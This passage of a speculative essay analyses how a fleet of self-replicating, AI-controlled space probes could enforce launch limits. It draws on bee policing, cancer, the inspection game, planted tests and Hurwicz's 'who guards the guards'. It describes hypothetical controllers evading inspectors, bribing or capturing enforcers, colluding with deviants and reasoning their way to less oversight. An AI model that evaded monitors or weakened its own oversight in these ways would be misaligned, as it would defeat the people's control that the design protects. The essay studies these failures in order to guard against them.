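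Strict launch limits would remove much of the incentive to shirk. Frank illustrates the principle with the production of eggs and sperm, in which each of two paired chromosomes normally has an equal chance of being passed on. Because neither chromosome can gain at the other's expense, each does better only if the whole organism does. Likewise, if every probe may launch only two daughters, and none before a set date, a shirker cannot legally use the resources it saves to launch more daughters or launch them sooner. This protection lasts only while enough probes still enforce the limits.

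### When policing spreads

In *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups* (Frank, 1995), the question is how the first replicating molecules formed cooperative groups when parasites could take the benefits and contribute nothing. The model gives each individual two traits, a for its effort at policing and z for its effort at grabbing more than its share. If grabbing itself costs nothing, an individual's fitness is

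w = (1 − ca) × [ā + (1 − ā)z/z̄] × [1 − (1 − ā)z̄]

A bar marks the average for the group, and c is what an individual gives up by policing. The first factor is what an individual has left after policing. The second is its share of the group's resources. Policing divides a fraction ā of those resources equally and leaves the rest to competition. The third is the group's total output, which falls as members grab more.

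Relatedness r is 1 in a group of identical copies. In a group of n strangers it is 1/n, because each individual counts as a member of its own group. Without policing, grabbing settles at 1 − r, which reduces everyone's fitness to r, so ten strangers waste nine tenths of what they could produce. An individual that starts to police gives up a fraction c of its fitness r, a loss of cr. Its policing restores output at a rate of 1 − r, and a share r of that gain goes to itself and its kin. Policing therefore spreads if r(1 − r) > cr, which simplifies to r < 1 − c.

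Policing benefits unrelated individuals most, because close relatives already restrain themselves. While a fleet's probes are faithful copies, their relatedness (r) is close to 1, and selection does not favor enforcement because there is almost no selfish behavior to repress. Selection favors enforcement only once the lineages have diverged enough to do real damage.

The model also assumes that policing helps the group at once. Culling a defector usually pays later, if at all, so Frank's model of ostracism is a closer match. Individuals cooperate or behave selfishly in one period, the cooperators may expel selfish members at a cost, and those that remain interact again. Policing can then spread from nothing if

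c < K(d − r)/(1 − d)

where d is the cost of cooperating and K is the weight of the second period relative to the first. With r = 0.1, d = 0.2 and K = 1, policing spreads if c is below 0.125. With K = 10 the limit is 1.25. Probes would have a long second period. Neighbouring stars typically drift apart at tens of kilometres per second, so two probes 5 light-years apart would stay neighbours for some 50,000 years, enough time for a factory like Freitas's to build 100 daughters.

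In this model, competition between groups holds second-order free riders in check, because groups without police produce less. It is doubtful that this would work among probes. Some honeybee colonies are "anarchistic", meaning that many of the workers' eggs grow into adults. Researchers have bred lines with much more of this behaviour, and Châline reports that their colonies soon fail, partly from inbreeding and partly because workers lay male eggs in the cells where the next generation of workers should grow. A tumour, too, normally dies with its body. But a region of space overrun by defectors would survive and launch more probes than the regions around it, so competition between regions could favour the defectors unless enforcers can confine them.

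Frank also finds that stronger members do most of the policing, because the same effort uses a smaller fraction of their resources. Small differences in resources are enough to reduce weaker members' contribution to zero. In a fleet, the old systems with the largest industries would probably do most of the enforcing, and new colonies at the frontier, where a defector has the most room to expand, would do the least.

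### How honeybees police one another

Worker honeybees are the best-studied example of policing in nature. They cannot mate, but their unfertilised eggs can develop into males. In 1988 the biologist Francis Ratnieks, following others earlier in the decade, worked out when workers should stop one another from reproducing. A worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own son and 0.25 to the queen's son, who is her brother. Her relatedness to a sister's son is 0.375 if the queen mated once, but 0.15 if the queen mated with ten males. If the queen has mated with more than two males, each worker does best by laying her own eggs and destroying her sisters' eggs.

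Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, which made the species a good place to look for worker policing. Ratnieks and Visscher (1989), in *Worker policing in the honeybee*, tested whether workers could tell queen-laid eggs from worker-laid eggs. According to Ratnieks's lecture slides, *Male Production*, the experimenters took queen-laid eggs from colonies with a queen and worker-laid eggs from colonies without one. They used forceps to move both kinds into neighbouring cells of a comb, put the comb into another hive behind a mesh that kept that hive's queen away, and counted the surviving eggs at intervals. Many of the worker-laid eggs were gone within an hour, and all 15 colonies in the study discriminated against them.

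Visscher's *Reproductive conflict in honey bees* (1996) reports that fewer than 1 in 100 worker-laid eggs survived to develop in the 1989 study. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* (2014) reports that in experiments of this kind, workers typically killed about 98 percent of worker-laid eggs but also about 50 percent of queen-laid ones, though handling the eggs and moving them to unrelated colonies may have caused much of that loss. In the 2014 study, queen-laid eggs were left in place, and workers wrongly removed 9.6 percent of those in male cells and 4.1 percent of those in worker cells over two days. The queen refilled 85 percent of the emptied male cells and 61 percent of the emptied worker cells within three days, so errors left only about 1.5 percent of the colony's cells empty. A bee colony can therefore replace most wrongly killed eggs within days, whereas a fleet that culled a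 sound probe would wait 500 years for a replacement.

The bees also show why mutual policing can outperform a central guard. Ratnieks points out that a queen can watch a small nest, but not a hive of up to 50,000 workers. When workers police one another, the number of police grows with the colony.

Across species, relatedness predicts policing well but not completely. Ratnieks lists 7 species in which workers are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, and workers police in all of them. Workers also police in 7 of the 34 listed species in which this is not so. *Platythyrea punctata*, an ant that reproduces by cloning, also polices, which Châline takes as a sign that worker reproduction harms the colony. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) reports that workers police to make the colony more efficient, not purely because of relatedness.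 Probes copy themselves without mating, so they have no equivalent of the choice between brothers and nephews. Enforcement would have to benefit them as it does the clonal ant, by preventing damage to the group.

Policing can also continue after it has stopped being useful. When a colony loses its queen and cannot replace her, workers normally stop destroying one another's eggs and raise a last batch of males. Châline studied a colony in which the workers didn't stop, and it died without producing any males. Probes that had permanently lost contact with their licensing authority could also die out without descendants if the charter never allowed launches to resume.

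### Why success weakens enforcement

Good policing can deter violations as well as punish them. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004), in *When Resistance Is Useless*, modelled a worker that stops helping the colony to lay eggs. In a honeybee colony of 35,000, losing one helper has little effect, so even a small chance of raising a son makes laying worthwhile. Workers should give up laying entirely only if policing destroys more than 99.8 percent of their eggs. In a hornet colony of 400, where each worker's labour matters more, the threshold is 97.7 percent.

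Honeybee workers have almost given up laying eggs in colonies with a queen. Visscher estimated that only about 1 worker in 10,000 does so, but that these few lay about 7 percent of the male eggs. Other workers remove half of these eggs within about 27 minutes, and only about 1 adult male in 1,000 is a worker's son. Visscher calls the result a stalemate because both the violations and the policing continue.

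The model by Wenseleers and colleagues treats the strength of policing as fixed. If inspectors can save effort by doing less, perfect deterrence undermines itself, because inspectors who never find violations have little reason to keep looking. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s with the inspection game, which they first applied to arms control.

Suppose an enforcer produces 0.02 fewer daughters for each inspection it makes, and catching a violation saves it 2. Inspecting is then worthwhile only if more than 1 percent of suspects are in violation. A suspect gains 0.2 daughters from a violation that nobody inspects and loses 2 if an inspector catches it, so violating is worthwhile if the chance of inspection is below 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. If enforcers always inspected, suspects would comply and the enforcers would do better to stop, but suspects would then start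 violating again. The only stable combination is for suspects to violate 1 percent of the time and enforcers to inspect about 9 percent of the time.

Harsher punishment doesn't reduce violations in this game. If a caught violator lost 4 daughters instead of 2, enforcers would inspect only about 5 percent of the time, and suspects would still violate 1 percent of the time. The violation rate depends on what inspectors lose and gain by inspecting, so halving the loss from each inspection would halve the violation rate. Lineages that don't reason about the game can end up near the same rates through selection, or cycle around them as predator and prey populations do.

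An enforcer that could commit itself to inspecting 10 percent of the time would make violation unprofitable, and suspects that understood this would stop. Its inspections would then find no violations but still reduce its output by 0.002 daughters per generation, or 0.1 percent. A lineage that secretly stopped inspecting would avoid that loss. Starting from one probe in a million, it would equal the inspecting lineages in number after about 13,800 generations, well within the 20,000 hops of a galactic expansion.

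A long period of successful policing may also make its failure worse. In Frank's model, if competing does individuals no harm, strong policing leads them to compete harder, because most of their effort goes into getting past the police. Frank compares them to deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure suits the depths but bursts them at the surface. A fleet might similarly accumulate lineages with a strong drive to replicate, kept harmless only by strict enforcement. If enforcement then lapsed, these lineages would spread much faster than the original probes could have.

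### Planted test cases

A fleet could test its inspectors by presenting them with deviants made for the purpose, much as airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep baggage screeners alert. If one probe in a million is deviant, an inspector that examines 1,000 probes has about a 0.1 percent chance of encountering a real deviant, so without tests it will probably never find out whether its methods still work. If 1 percent of its inspections are tests, it will face about ten. An inspector that detects 99 percent of deviants will pass all ten about 90 percent of the time, while one that now detects only half will do so about once in 1,000 times.

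Tests also change the inspection game by giving enforcers a reason to inspect even when there are no real violations. If an enforcer loses 2 daughters for missing a planted case, it does better by inspecting once slightly more than 1 percent of cases are plants. The plants also expose shirkers, since a probe that files clean reports without looking will miss every plant.

Inspectors that learn from experience could come to treat planted deviants as normal. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* describes a similar effect in ants. Researchers kept groups of workers without a queen and gave them worker-laid eggs, queen-laid eggs or none. At the start, at most 4 percent of worker-laid eggs survived a day with any group. After nine weeks, 77 percent survived with the ants that had been given worker-laid eggs, compared with 24 percent for those given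 queen-laid eggs and 18 percent for those given none. Every group became less vigilant, perhaps because there was no queen, but the drop was largest among ants used to worker-laid eggs. Testers should therefore reveal each planted deviant as soon as the inspector has given its verdict.

The planted tests must be realistic without being dangerous. A forged launch record, or a deviant controller running on a sealed computer with no access to a factory, would be much safer than a working probe. Someone must also prepare the tests and penalise probes that fail them, which gives a lineage another duty it could neglect to save resources.

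### The comparison with cancer

Wiley estimates that a fleet's risk of a runaway lineage is 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer, which, if correct, would make monitoring and culling unnecessary. The ratio comes from the roughly 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a human lifetime, 100,000 times the number of replications needed to fill the galaxy. Wiley adds that many people never have a malignant tumour, and that designers with foresight should do far better than blind evolution. Ellery gives some support to that last point. On one theory of cancer, every cell multiplies by default and the body has to restrain it, but designers need not build machines that way.

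The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in five develops cancer at some point. That alone doesn't defeat the argument, since dividing one in five by 100,000 still gives a risk of only one in 500,000. The argument's weak step is its assumption that a probe's replication is no more likely to go wrong than a cell's division.

Mice show how unreliable that assumption is. A mouse weighs about 1/3,000 as much as a person and lives about 1/30 as long. If its cells divide about as often as ours, it goes through very roughly 1/100,000 as many divisions, the same ratio as in Wiley's comparison. Old laboratory mice often get cancer, although by the same reasoning hardly any should. The usual explanation is that wild mice seldom live long enough for cancer to matter, so selection has done little to improve their defences. Human defences are better because many of our ancestors with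 worse ones died before they could have more children.

The tuning is incomplete even in humans. Ellery notes that childhood cancers, though rare, are concentrated in the brain, bone and white blood cells, which have recently evolved quickly or been under strong selection from parasites. This suggests that defences lag behind when a body's design changes. A probe fleet would be an entirely new design and might be the only one of its kind. No earlier fleets would have failed and been replaced by better-protected ones. Its founders could run simulations and small trials, but these would have to include faults that nobody had anticipated.

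Counting replications also leaves out deviations that arise between them. If controllers change their goals through experience, running time is the better measure. A human body has about 30 trillion cells and lasts about 80 years, which comes to 2.4 × 10¹⁵ cell-years. A hundred billion probes that each ran for 10 million years would accumulate 10¹⁸ probe-years, about 400 times as many, so by this measure the fleet has more opportunities to go wrong than the body does.

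### Enforcers that value the charter

Bees police because policing helped their ancestors pass on their genes, but a controller as intelligent as Wiley expects could police because it understands what would happen if it didn't. In the neighbourhood of ten, a controller that cared about the charter would compare the 0.1 daughters that enforcement saves everyone with the 0.02 lost by enforcing, and enforce. People sometimes behave this way. Frank traces the idea to Adam Smith, who argued that individuals with enough common interest in their group's good would join together to suppress members who acted against it.

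A lineage willing to bear the burden of enforcement is still subject to selection, but selection can act against that willingness only if some daughter probes lack it. Accurate copying could make such probes very rare. If one replication in a trillion produced one, there would be about a 10 percent chance that any appeared while the fleet filled the galaxy. If the rate were one in a billion, about 100 would appear, and the outcome would depend on how much they gained by not enforcing.

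The gain from shirking could be small. A shirking lineage that starts at one in a million needs an advantage of about 0.07 percent per generation to reach equal numbers within 20,000 generations. With an advantage of 0.01 percent, it would reach only about seven in a million. If a daughter takes 500 years to build, 0.07 percent of that time is about four months. An inspection routine that delayed each daughter by less than this might survive the whole expansion despite occasional shirkers, provided that new ones did not keep appearing in large numbers.

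This is the most hopeful case for enforcement, and it is stronger than the insect models suggest. It still relies on copying a disposition, which is harder to check than copying a file. A controller that keeps learning might also lose the disposition through reasoning that seems sound. After inspecting its neighbours for a million years and finding nothing, it could sincerely conclude that inspecting half as often would better serve the charter's purposes, and its daughters could halve the rate again for the same reason. The charter could guard against this by setting a numerical minimum inspection rate, as it does for launches, and by stating in advance that a long run of clean results is no reason to go below it.

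## How enforcers are evaded or captured

A minimum inspection rate keeps enforcers looking, but it doesn't make them recognise what they see or act on it honestly. Enforcement can still fail in four ways:

- A deviant passes inspection because a sound enforcer is looking for the wrong signs.
- An outsider subverts an enforcer, for example by rewriting its software or bribing it.
- An enforcer exempts itself and breaks the rules it imposes on its neighbours.
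- Enforcers and the probes they inspect deviate together, so each approves of the other.

A deviant probe that passes inspection has evaded its enforcers. Subversion, self-exemption and joint deviation are forms of capture, in which enforcers come to serve a deviant lineage or become one. Better instruments help against evasion, but a captured enforcer could use them to find the probes that might oppose it. An honest neighbour could expose self-exemption by counting the enforcer's own launches. Joint deviation is harder to expose because all the local records match, for example when a parent's factory has corrupted both a probe and its inspector.

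### Deviants that pass inspection

Honeybees police one another well, but one lineage has escaped their policing since 1990. Workers of the Cape honeybee, from southern South Africa, can produce daughters without mating, unlike most honeybee workers. In 1990 beekeepers moved Cape bees north into the range of another subspecies, and the descendants of a single Cape worker began to invade that subspecies' colonies. Martin et al. (2002), in *Parasitic Cape honeybee workers, Apis mellifera capensis, evade policing*, found that the invaders succeed because they develop working ovaries even when the host colony has a queen, and because the host workers fail to kill their eggs.

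The invaded colony loses its queen and eventually dies. *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* (Neumann and Pirk, 2019) puts the losses at thousands of colonies a year and the clone's range at about 275,000 square kilometres. In Live Science's *Single bee is making an immortal clone army*, the biologist Benjamin Oldroyd compares the clones to tumour cells because they don't have to be healthy as long as enough of them survive to exploit the host.

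Host colonies have some defence against the adult invaders. Neumann and Pirk put newly emerged clone workers into four host colonies, removed the survivors after ten days, and introduced a new batch 36 hours later. Average daily losses doubled from 19.7 percent in the first batch to 39.4 percent in the second, and the hosts ejected most of the second batch before they could reproduce, apparently because the colonies had learned to recognise them. Enforcers could learn in the same way, and one that discovered a new kind of deviant could broadcast a description that would travel faster than the deviant's ships.

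Deviant probes differ from the parasitic bees in two ways. A parasitic bee needs host workers to raise its young, so it eventually destroys what it lives on, whereas a deviant probe carries its own factory and needs no host. The host bees were also unprepared for the clone because beekeepers had brought it from elsewhere, but a deviant probe would usually arise among neighbours that knew its ancestry.

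Transmissible cancers evade a more elaborate form of inspection. Their cells spread from one animal to another as living grafts, which the new host's immune system should reject. *The ecology and evolution of wildlife cancers* reports nine such cancers: one in dogs, two in Tasmanian devils and six in marine bivalves. Most vertebrate cells carry surface molecules called MHC, which display fragments of the cell's contents for immune cells called T cells to check. *Immunology of naturally transmissible tumours* (Siddle and Kaufman, 2014) reports that fewer than 5 percent of the dog tumour's cells display MHC while the tumour is growing. The share later rises to 30 to 40 percent, and the dog's immune system usually brings the tumour under control.

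The first devil tumour also lacks MHC on its surface, but it kills nearly every animal it infects. According to *Applied ecoimmunology*, it has reduced the devil population by 77 percent. *Demonstration of immune responses against devil facial tumour disease* concludes that the tumour's methods of evasion are mainly responsible. Biologists had initially wondered whether the cause was the devils' low genetic diversity or a weak immune system.

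The tumour cells have switched off their genes for displaying MHC, at least in part through chemical changes to the proteins that package DNA. The genes have no structural mutations that would explain the loss, and a signalling molecule called interferon-gamma can switch them back on. An inspector that compared only the gene sequences would miss the problem, just as a probe's inspector would miss a learned goal if it checked only the original code.

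A fleet could quarantine any probe that doesn't provide the expected evidence. Natural killer cells can similarly attack cells that lack MHC molecules, though nobody knows why they ignore the first Tasmanian devil facial tumour. This rule would still miss some deviants, since the second devil tumour displays MHC and spreads anyway.

Enforcer probes have an advantage over Tasmanian devils because they can share what they discover, while each devil's immune system has to learn to recognise the tumour for itself. *Expression of the Nonclassical MHC Class I, Saha-UD in the Transmissible Cancer* reports that the first tumour is becoming endemic, with falling transmission and growing tolerance among devils. This adaptation may save the species, but a fleet that tolerated a defecting lineage would no longer be containing it.

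The dog tumour also interferes with the immune system directly, by releasing a substance that suppresses T cells and natural killer cells. A deviant probe could similarly subvert an enforcer from outside, by attacking its software or offering it a bribe. The Austrian research institute IIASA (2019) describes a model of bribery in which institutional corruption and cooperation alternately rise and fall. An enforcer that wanted more copies of itself would be easy to bribe, because a deviant about to launch three ships could offer to carry a copy on each.

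Siddle and Kaufman add that the dog tumour, the oldest known cancer at about 10,000 years, may have started as a macrophage, an immune cell that engulfs invaders. If so, the tumour descends from one of the body's enforcers.

### The argument that selection will corrupt enforcers

The capture argument has four premises:

1. Enforcers replicate.
2. They differ from one another, and their copies inherit the differences.
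3. An enforcer that misuses its power to cull can make room for its own lineage.
4. Nothing above the enforcers reliably checks them.

If all four conditions hold, selection favours enforcers that misuse their position. Nobody has to plan a takeover, and the first corrupt enforcer may sincerely believe its rivals are deviant.

Building enforcers that can't copy themselves answers the first premise only if an enforcer's conduct doesn't affect how many others like it the fleet builds. Under Forethought's proposal, every ship must carry a copy of the nightwatchman, so a nightwatchman that approves more launches gets more copies. Suppose one applies the rules a little loosely and approves an average of 2.02 launches where the others approve 2. Its type gains 1 percent on the strict type each generation, so even if it started out very rare, it would outnumber the strict type long before the fleet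 had filled the galaxy. It never has to cull a probe unjustly. The probes it supervises deviate with it and have no reason to complain, because they gain too.

The founders could break this link by building each new system's enforcers from a sealed plan and never copying an enforcer that has already served. A corrupt enforcer might ruin its own system, but it would leave no copies elsewhere. Similarly, an animal's immune cells multiply and adapt during its life but normally die with it, while its young inherit their genes through eggs and sperm. The old enforcers could still pass on what they learned in reports, which new enforcers could read critically.

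Sterility can also be fragile. *A Single SNP Turns a Social Honey Bee (Apis mellifera) Worker into a Selfish Parasite* (Aumer, Stolle and colleagues, 2019) compared 21 Cape honey bee workers that laid female eggs with 21 that laid male ones, at more than seven million places where their DNA varied. Every worker in the first group, and none in the second, had one single-letter change that altered a protein. *A Single Gene Causes Thelytokous Parthenogenesis* (Yagound, 2020) also traces the ability to lay female eggs to one gene, but it remains uncertain whether the single-letter change is the cause. Enforcers kept from replicating by a single safeguard could likewise be one change away from founding a lineage.

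A lock that limits replication is harder to build than one that forbids it. Ellery's cap on generations uses a tail of memory cells that gets shorter with each round of copying. This should be reliable if every machine builds one daughter per generation. A machine that builds two daughters with tails of equal length needs a second counter, such as a toggle switch, to stop it after the second. If that counter fails, the machine can keep building daughters without using up its tail. Ellery compares this to cancer, since 85 to 90 percent of human tumours contain an active enzyme that rebuilds the shortened ends of their chromosomes. The finding is based on an analysis of the design and an analogy with cells, and nobody has tested it in a working replicator.

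The analogy is imperfect because human cells carry the gene for this enzyme to meet the needs of the cells that produce eggs and sperm, whereas designers could leave any resetting tool out of a probe. But a factory that makes memory tails for its daughters already has what it needs to make longer ones.

As a last safeguard, Ellery proposes storing a computer virus in every machine. If a machine starts on a third daughter, the virus rewrites the machine's neural networks so that they only output their own settings. Cutting the networks' connections would be simpler, but tiny metal whiskers might grow across the gaps and restore them. The virus is in effect a small enforcer and could fail as larger ones do. If it relied on the broken counter, it would never act. A deviant that learned to trigger it could disable loyal probes.

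The usual reply to the second premise is that engineers can copy enforcers too accurately for selection to work on them. This is plausible for a fixed program, but enforcers that learn will still differ, and they may pass on those differences unless each new one starts from the original design. The fleet could also reset existing enforcers periodically, though each would then lose what it had learned about its neighbours. Even perfect copying doesn't protect against a flaw in the original design, which every enforcer would share.

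The third premise depends on who benefits from a conviction. Suppose every system in a region is occupied, and a corrupt enforcer falsely condemns one loyal neighbour every 100 generations and settles the empty system with its own daughter. This gives its lineage the same 1 percent advantage as the lenient nightwatchman. The corruption would also be hard to detect. If each enforcer inspects ten neighbours per generation and makes an honest mistake once in 10,000 inspections, an honest enforcer condemns an average of 0.1 loyal probes in 100 generations and the corrupt one condemns 1.1. A single wrong verdict is therefore weak evidence of corruption, and an auditor would have to combine the records of many enforcers from the same lineage.

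The fleet could reduce this incentive by drawing lots for vacant systems. If ten neighbours take part, the accuser wins an average of one draw in ten, and its advantage falls to 0.1 percent. Excluding the accuser and its close relatives from the draw would eliminate the gain, as long as whoever ran the draw was honest.

### When corrupt enforcers keep order

Capture need not end in collapse. In 2011 the biologists Francisco Úbeda and Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán published a model in which enforcers could break the rules they enforced. Individuals meet in pairs, and each one either cooperates or defects. Some also punish any defector they meet, at some loss to themselves. The four types are civilians that cooperate, civilians that defect, honest enforcers that cooperate and corrupt enforcers that defect. Enforcers have more power than civilians, so a corrupt enforcer suffers a smaller penalty than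 a defecting civilian when punished. Types that do well become more common.

According to Wilkins's (2011) summary of the result in *Egypt Week*, cooperating civilians and corrupt enforcers can coexist if the difference in power between them is modest. If it is large, corrupt enforcers take over and cooperation ends. In a university press release, *Researcher finds power and corruption may be good for society* (2010), Úbeda explains why the two can coexist. Punishing others puts enforcers at a disadvantage, but they are "compensated for their law enforcing by being able to dodge the law".

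*Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* (Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin, 2012) shows that corrupt enforcers can keep defecting civilians out of a population only if they have the privilege of a lighter penalty than civilians. Let p be the penalty for a civilian that defects, q the penalty for a corrupt enforcer, and c what an enforcer loses by punishing someone. When two corrupt enforcers meet, they punish each other, so each loses q + c. They can keep defecting civilians out only if p is greater than q + c.

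For example, suppose two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator loses 1. If p is 4 and c is 0.5, the ratio of cooperating civilians to corrupt enforcers settles at q − 0.5, as long as q is between 0.5 and 3.5.

| Penalty for a corrupt enforcer (q) | Where the population settles | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
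| 4, the same as for civilians | Defecting civilians take over | 0 |
| 3 | 71% cooperating civilians, 29% corrupt enforcers | 1.86 |
| 1 | 33% cooperating civilians, 67% corrupt enforcers | 0.33 |
| 0.5 or less | Corrupt enforcers only | Between −1 and −0.5 |

Everyone does much better with a small privilege than if all defected, but worse with a large one. A nightwatchman that nobody in its system could challenge would face no penalty, which puts it in the bottom row if its copies vary. But the prediction of collapse depends on the model. In *Hypocrisy and Corruption*, a selfish and powerful minority keeps everyone else cooperative even when the differences in power are large.

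Animals show both patterns. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin cite a social wasp in which the queen and rule-breaking workers do most of the punishing, and a queenless ant in which workers that don't reproduce attack those that could. To explain honest enforcement, they add a small benefit that cooperating civilians give to enforcers. Honest enforcement can then be stable if the penalties for civilians and enforcers both exceed what a defector gains by cheating a cooperator, which is 1 in the example. A population of trusting cooperators doesn't reach honest enforcement directly, because it first falls into general defection or corruption. But a population that begins with honest enforcers and severe enough penalties stays honest, which is encouraging for founders who can choose how their fleet begins.

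A fleet should reward enforcers for carrying out inspections and give them nothing extra for convictions. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that paying people to punish others made the targets of punishment contribute less. In Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin's model, by contrast, enforcers receive their reward whether or not they punish anyone.

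In these models, punishment leaves the offender alive and gains the punisher no territory. Neither assumption holds for culling. A corrupt enforcer could destroy the probes that would have punished it, so the stable mixture in the middle rows might not last among probes.

### Who guards the guards

The capture argument's fourth premise raises an old problem. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards a husband hired to watch his wife. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), the economist Leonid Hurwicz considers the threat of an infinite regress, in which every level of guards needs another level above it.

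A hierarchy of supervisors need not exhaust a fleet's resources. If each supervisor watched ten others, there would be about one supervisor for every nine ordinary probes (1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on), and eleven levels would cover a galaxy of 100 billion systems. But with stars 5 light-years apart, a supervisor responsible for a million systems would cover a region about 500 light-years across, so it would learn of many failures centuries late. No other probe would check the top supervisor, and if it became corrupt, it could replace honest subordinates at every level below it.

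Corruption can also spread upward. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Senior judicial officials stopped this with a sting operation, which advanced their careers and protected them from blame. Hurwicz concludes that self-interest can sometimes keep guards honest without an endless series of further guards. Planted test cases could keep a fleet's enforcers honest if the probes that ran the tests gained by exposing failures.

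Hurwicz's alternative to a hierarchy is a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. The circle succeeds if watching a guard is enough to make it behave truthfully. This condition is demanding, but it is easiest to meet when each guard can suspend the one it watches and an honest replacement takes over. Then even one honest guard can restore the circle. For example, if only guard 3 is honest, it exposes guard 2, whose replacement exposes guard 1. If each guard has an independent 1 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that all three are corrupt is one in a million.

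The same circle can spread corruption if the guards have the power to destroy one another. Guard 1 could condemn guard 3 before guard 3 exposed guard 2. If the corrupt guards also chose the replacements, they would soon control the whole circle. A common origin is just as dangerous. If one parent in 1,000 builds the same fault into all three guards, a corrupt circle is about 1,000 times more likely than if the guards became corrupt independently. A circle of probes should therefore draw its members from different lineages and let them suspend, but not destroy, one another.

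Long acquaintance among enforcers could help or hinder enforcement. In the model in *Emergence of specialized third-party enforcement*, each enforcer is tempted to leave punishment to the others. Because they deal with one another indefinitely, they can form a cohesive organisation in which all of them do their share, which benefits both the enforcers and those they police. But a group cohesive enough to punish idle members could also punish honest ones that refused to deviate with the rest.

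Hurwicz also places hope in voters, who can dismiss a corrupt supervisor, and in "intervenors", officials whose own ethics rule out corruption. Voting is risky in a fleet because the fastest replicators would have the most votes. Enforcers that valued the charter for its own sake would be intervenors, but the fleet would still need a way to recognise them.

A fixed core avoids the regress by removing the guard. Hurwicz's example is a parking lot with devices that slash the tyres of any car leaving by the wrong exit. The equivalent for a probe would be a formally verified version of the short program that holds the keys to its launch system. Selection would have little effect on such a program, because it never learns.

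The core is vulnerable because its proof covers only the situations its specification describes. Hurwicz distinguishes the legal game, in which players choose only among permitted moves, from the true game, which also includes illegal ones. A launch lock might be flawless in the legal game, but in the true game a probe could build a second launcher, feed the lock false readings or replace the lock's processor. The lock also couldn't detect a change in a controller's goals, because nobody has a precise definition of such a change to verify the lock against.

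A core would therefore be better at restraining enforcers than at replacing them. It could require signatures from two lineages before any culling, limit how many probes an enforcer could condemn in a century, and exclude the accuser from the lottery for vacant systems. A corrupt enforcer could still lie about what it had found, but it would struggle to gain more descendants by lying. These limits would also slow an honest enforcer facing a real outbreak, so the founders would have to weigh the danger of capture against the speed of the lineages they expected to fight.

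### One design or many

The founders have to decide whether to use the same enforcer design everywhere. Forethought notes that identical enforcers would share any bug, but that each extra design adds another chance of a serious flaw.

Suppose each design has an independent 1 percent chance of containing a fatal flaw. A fleet with one design has a 1 percent chance of losing everything. A fleet that divides its systems equally among ten designs has a 9.6 percent chance of losing at least a tenth of them, but a negligible chance of losing them all. On average, both fleets lose 1 percent of their systems.

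Whether one design or ten is safer depends on whether a failure can spread. If neighbours can contain a rogue region, ten designs are safer, because the fleet will almost certainly keep most of its systems. If one rogue system could destroy the rest, for example by triggering vacuum decay, a single design is safer. A single design is also safer if a rogue enforcer's descendants would each leave more than one successor on average, which would put them above the containment threshold.

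The founders could avoid much of this trade-off by putting several designs in every system. If three designs vote and enforcement fails only when at least two are flawed, the chance of failure is about 0.03 percent. A flawed design must not be able to disable the other two, so each would need its own hardware and power supply.

This calculation again assumes that the designs fail independently. If their flaws had a correlation of 0.21, the average that Hossain and colleagues measured among small AI judges, the chance that at least two of the three were flawed could be as high as 0.65 percent, not much below the 1 percent for a single design. Separate teams and different methods might lower the correlation, but all three designs would still enforce the same charter, including any rule its writers got wrong.
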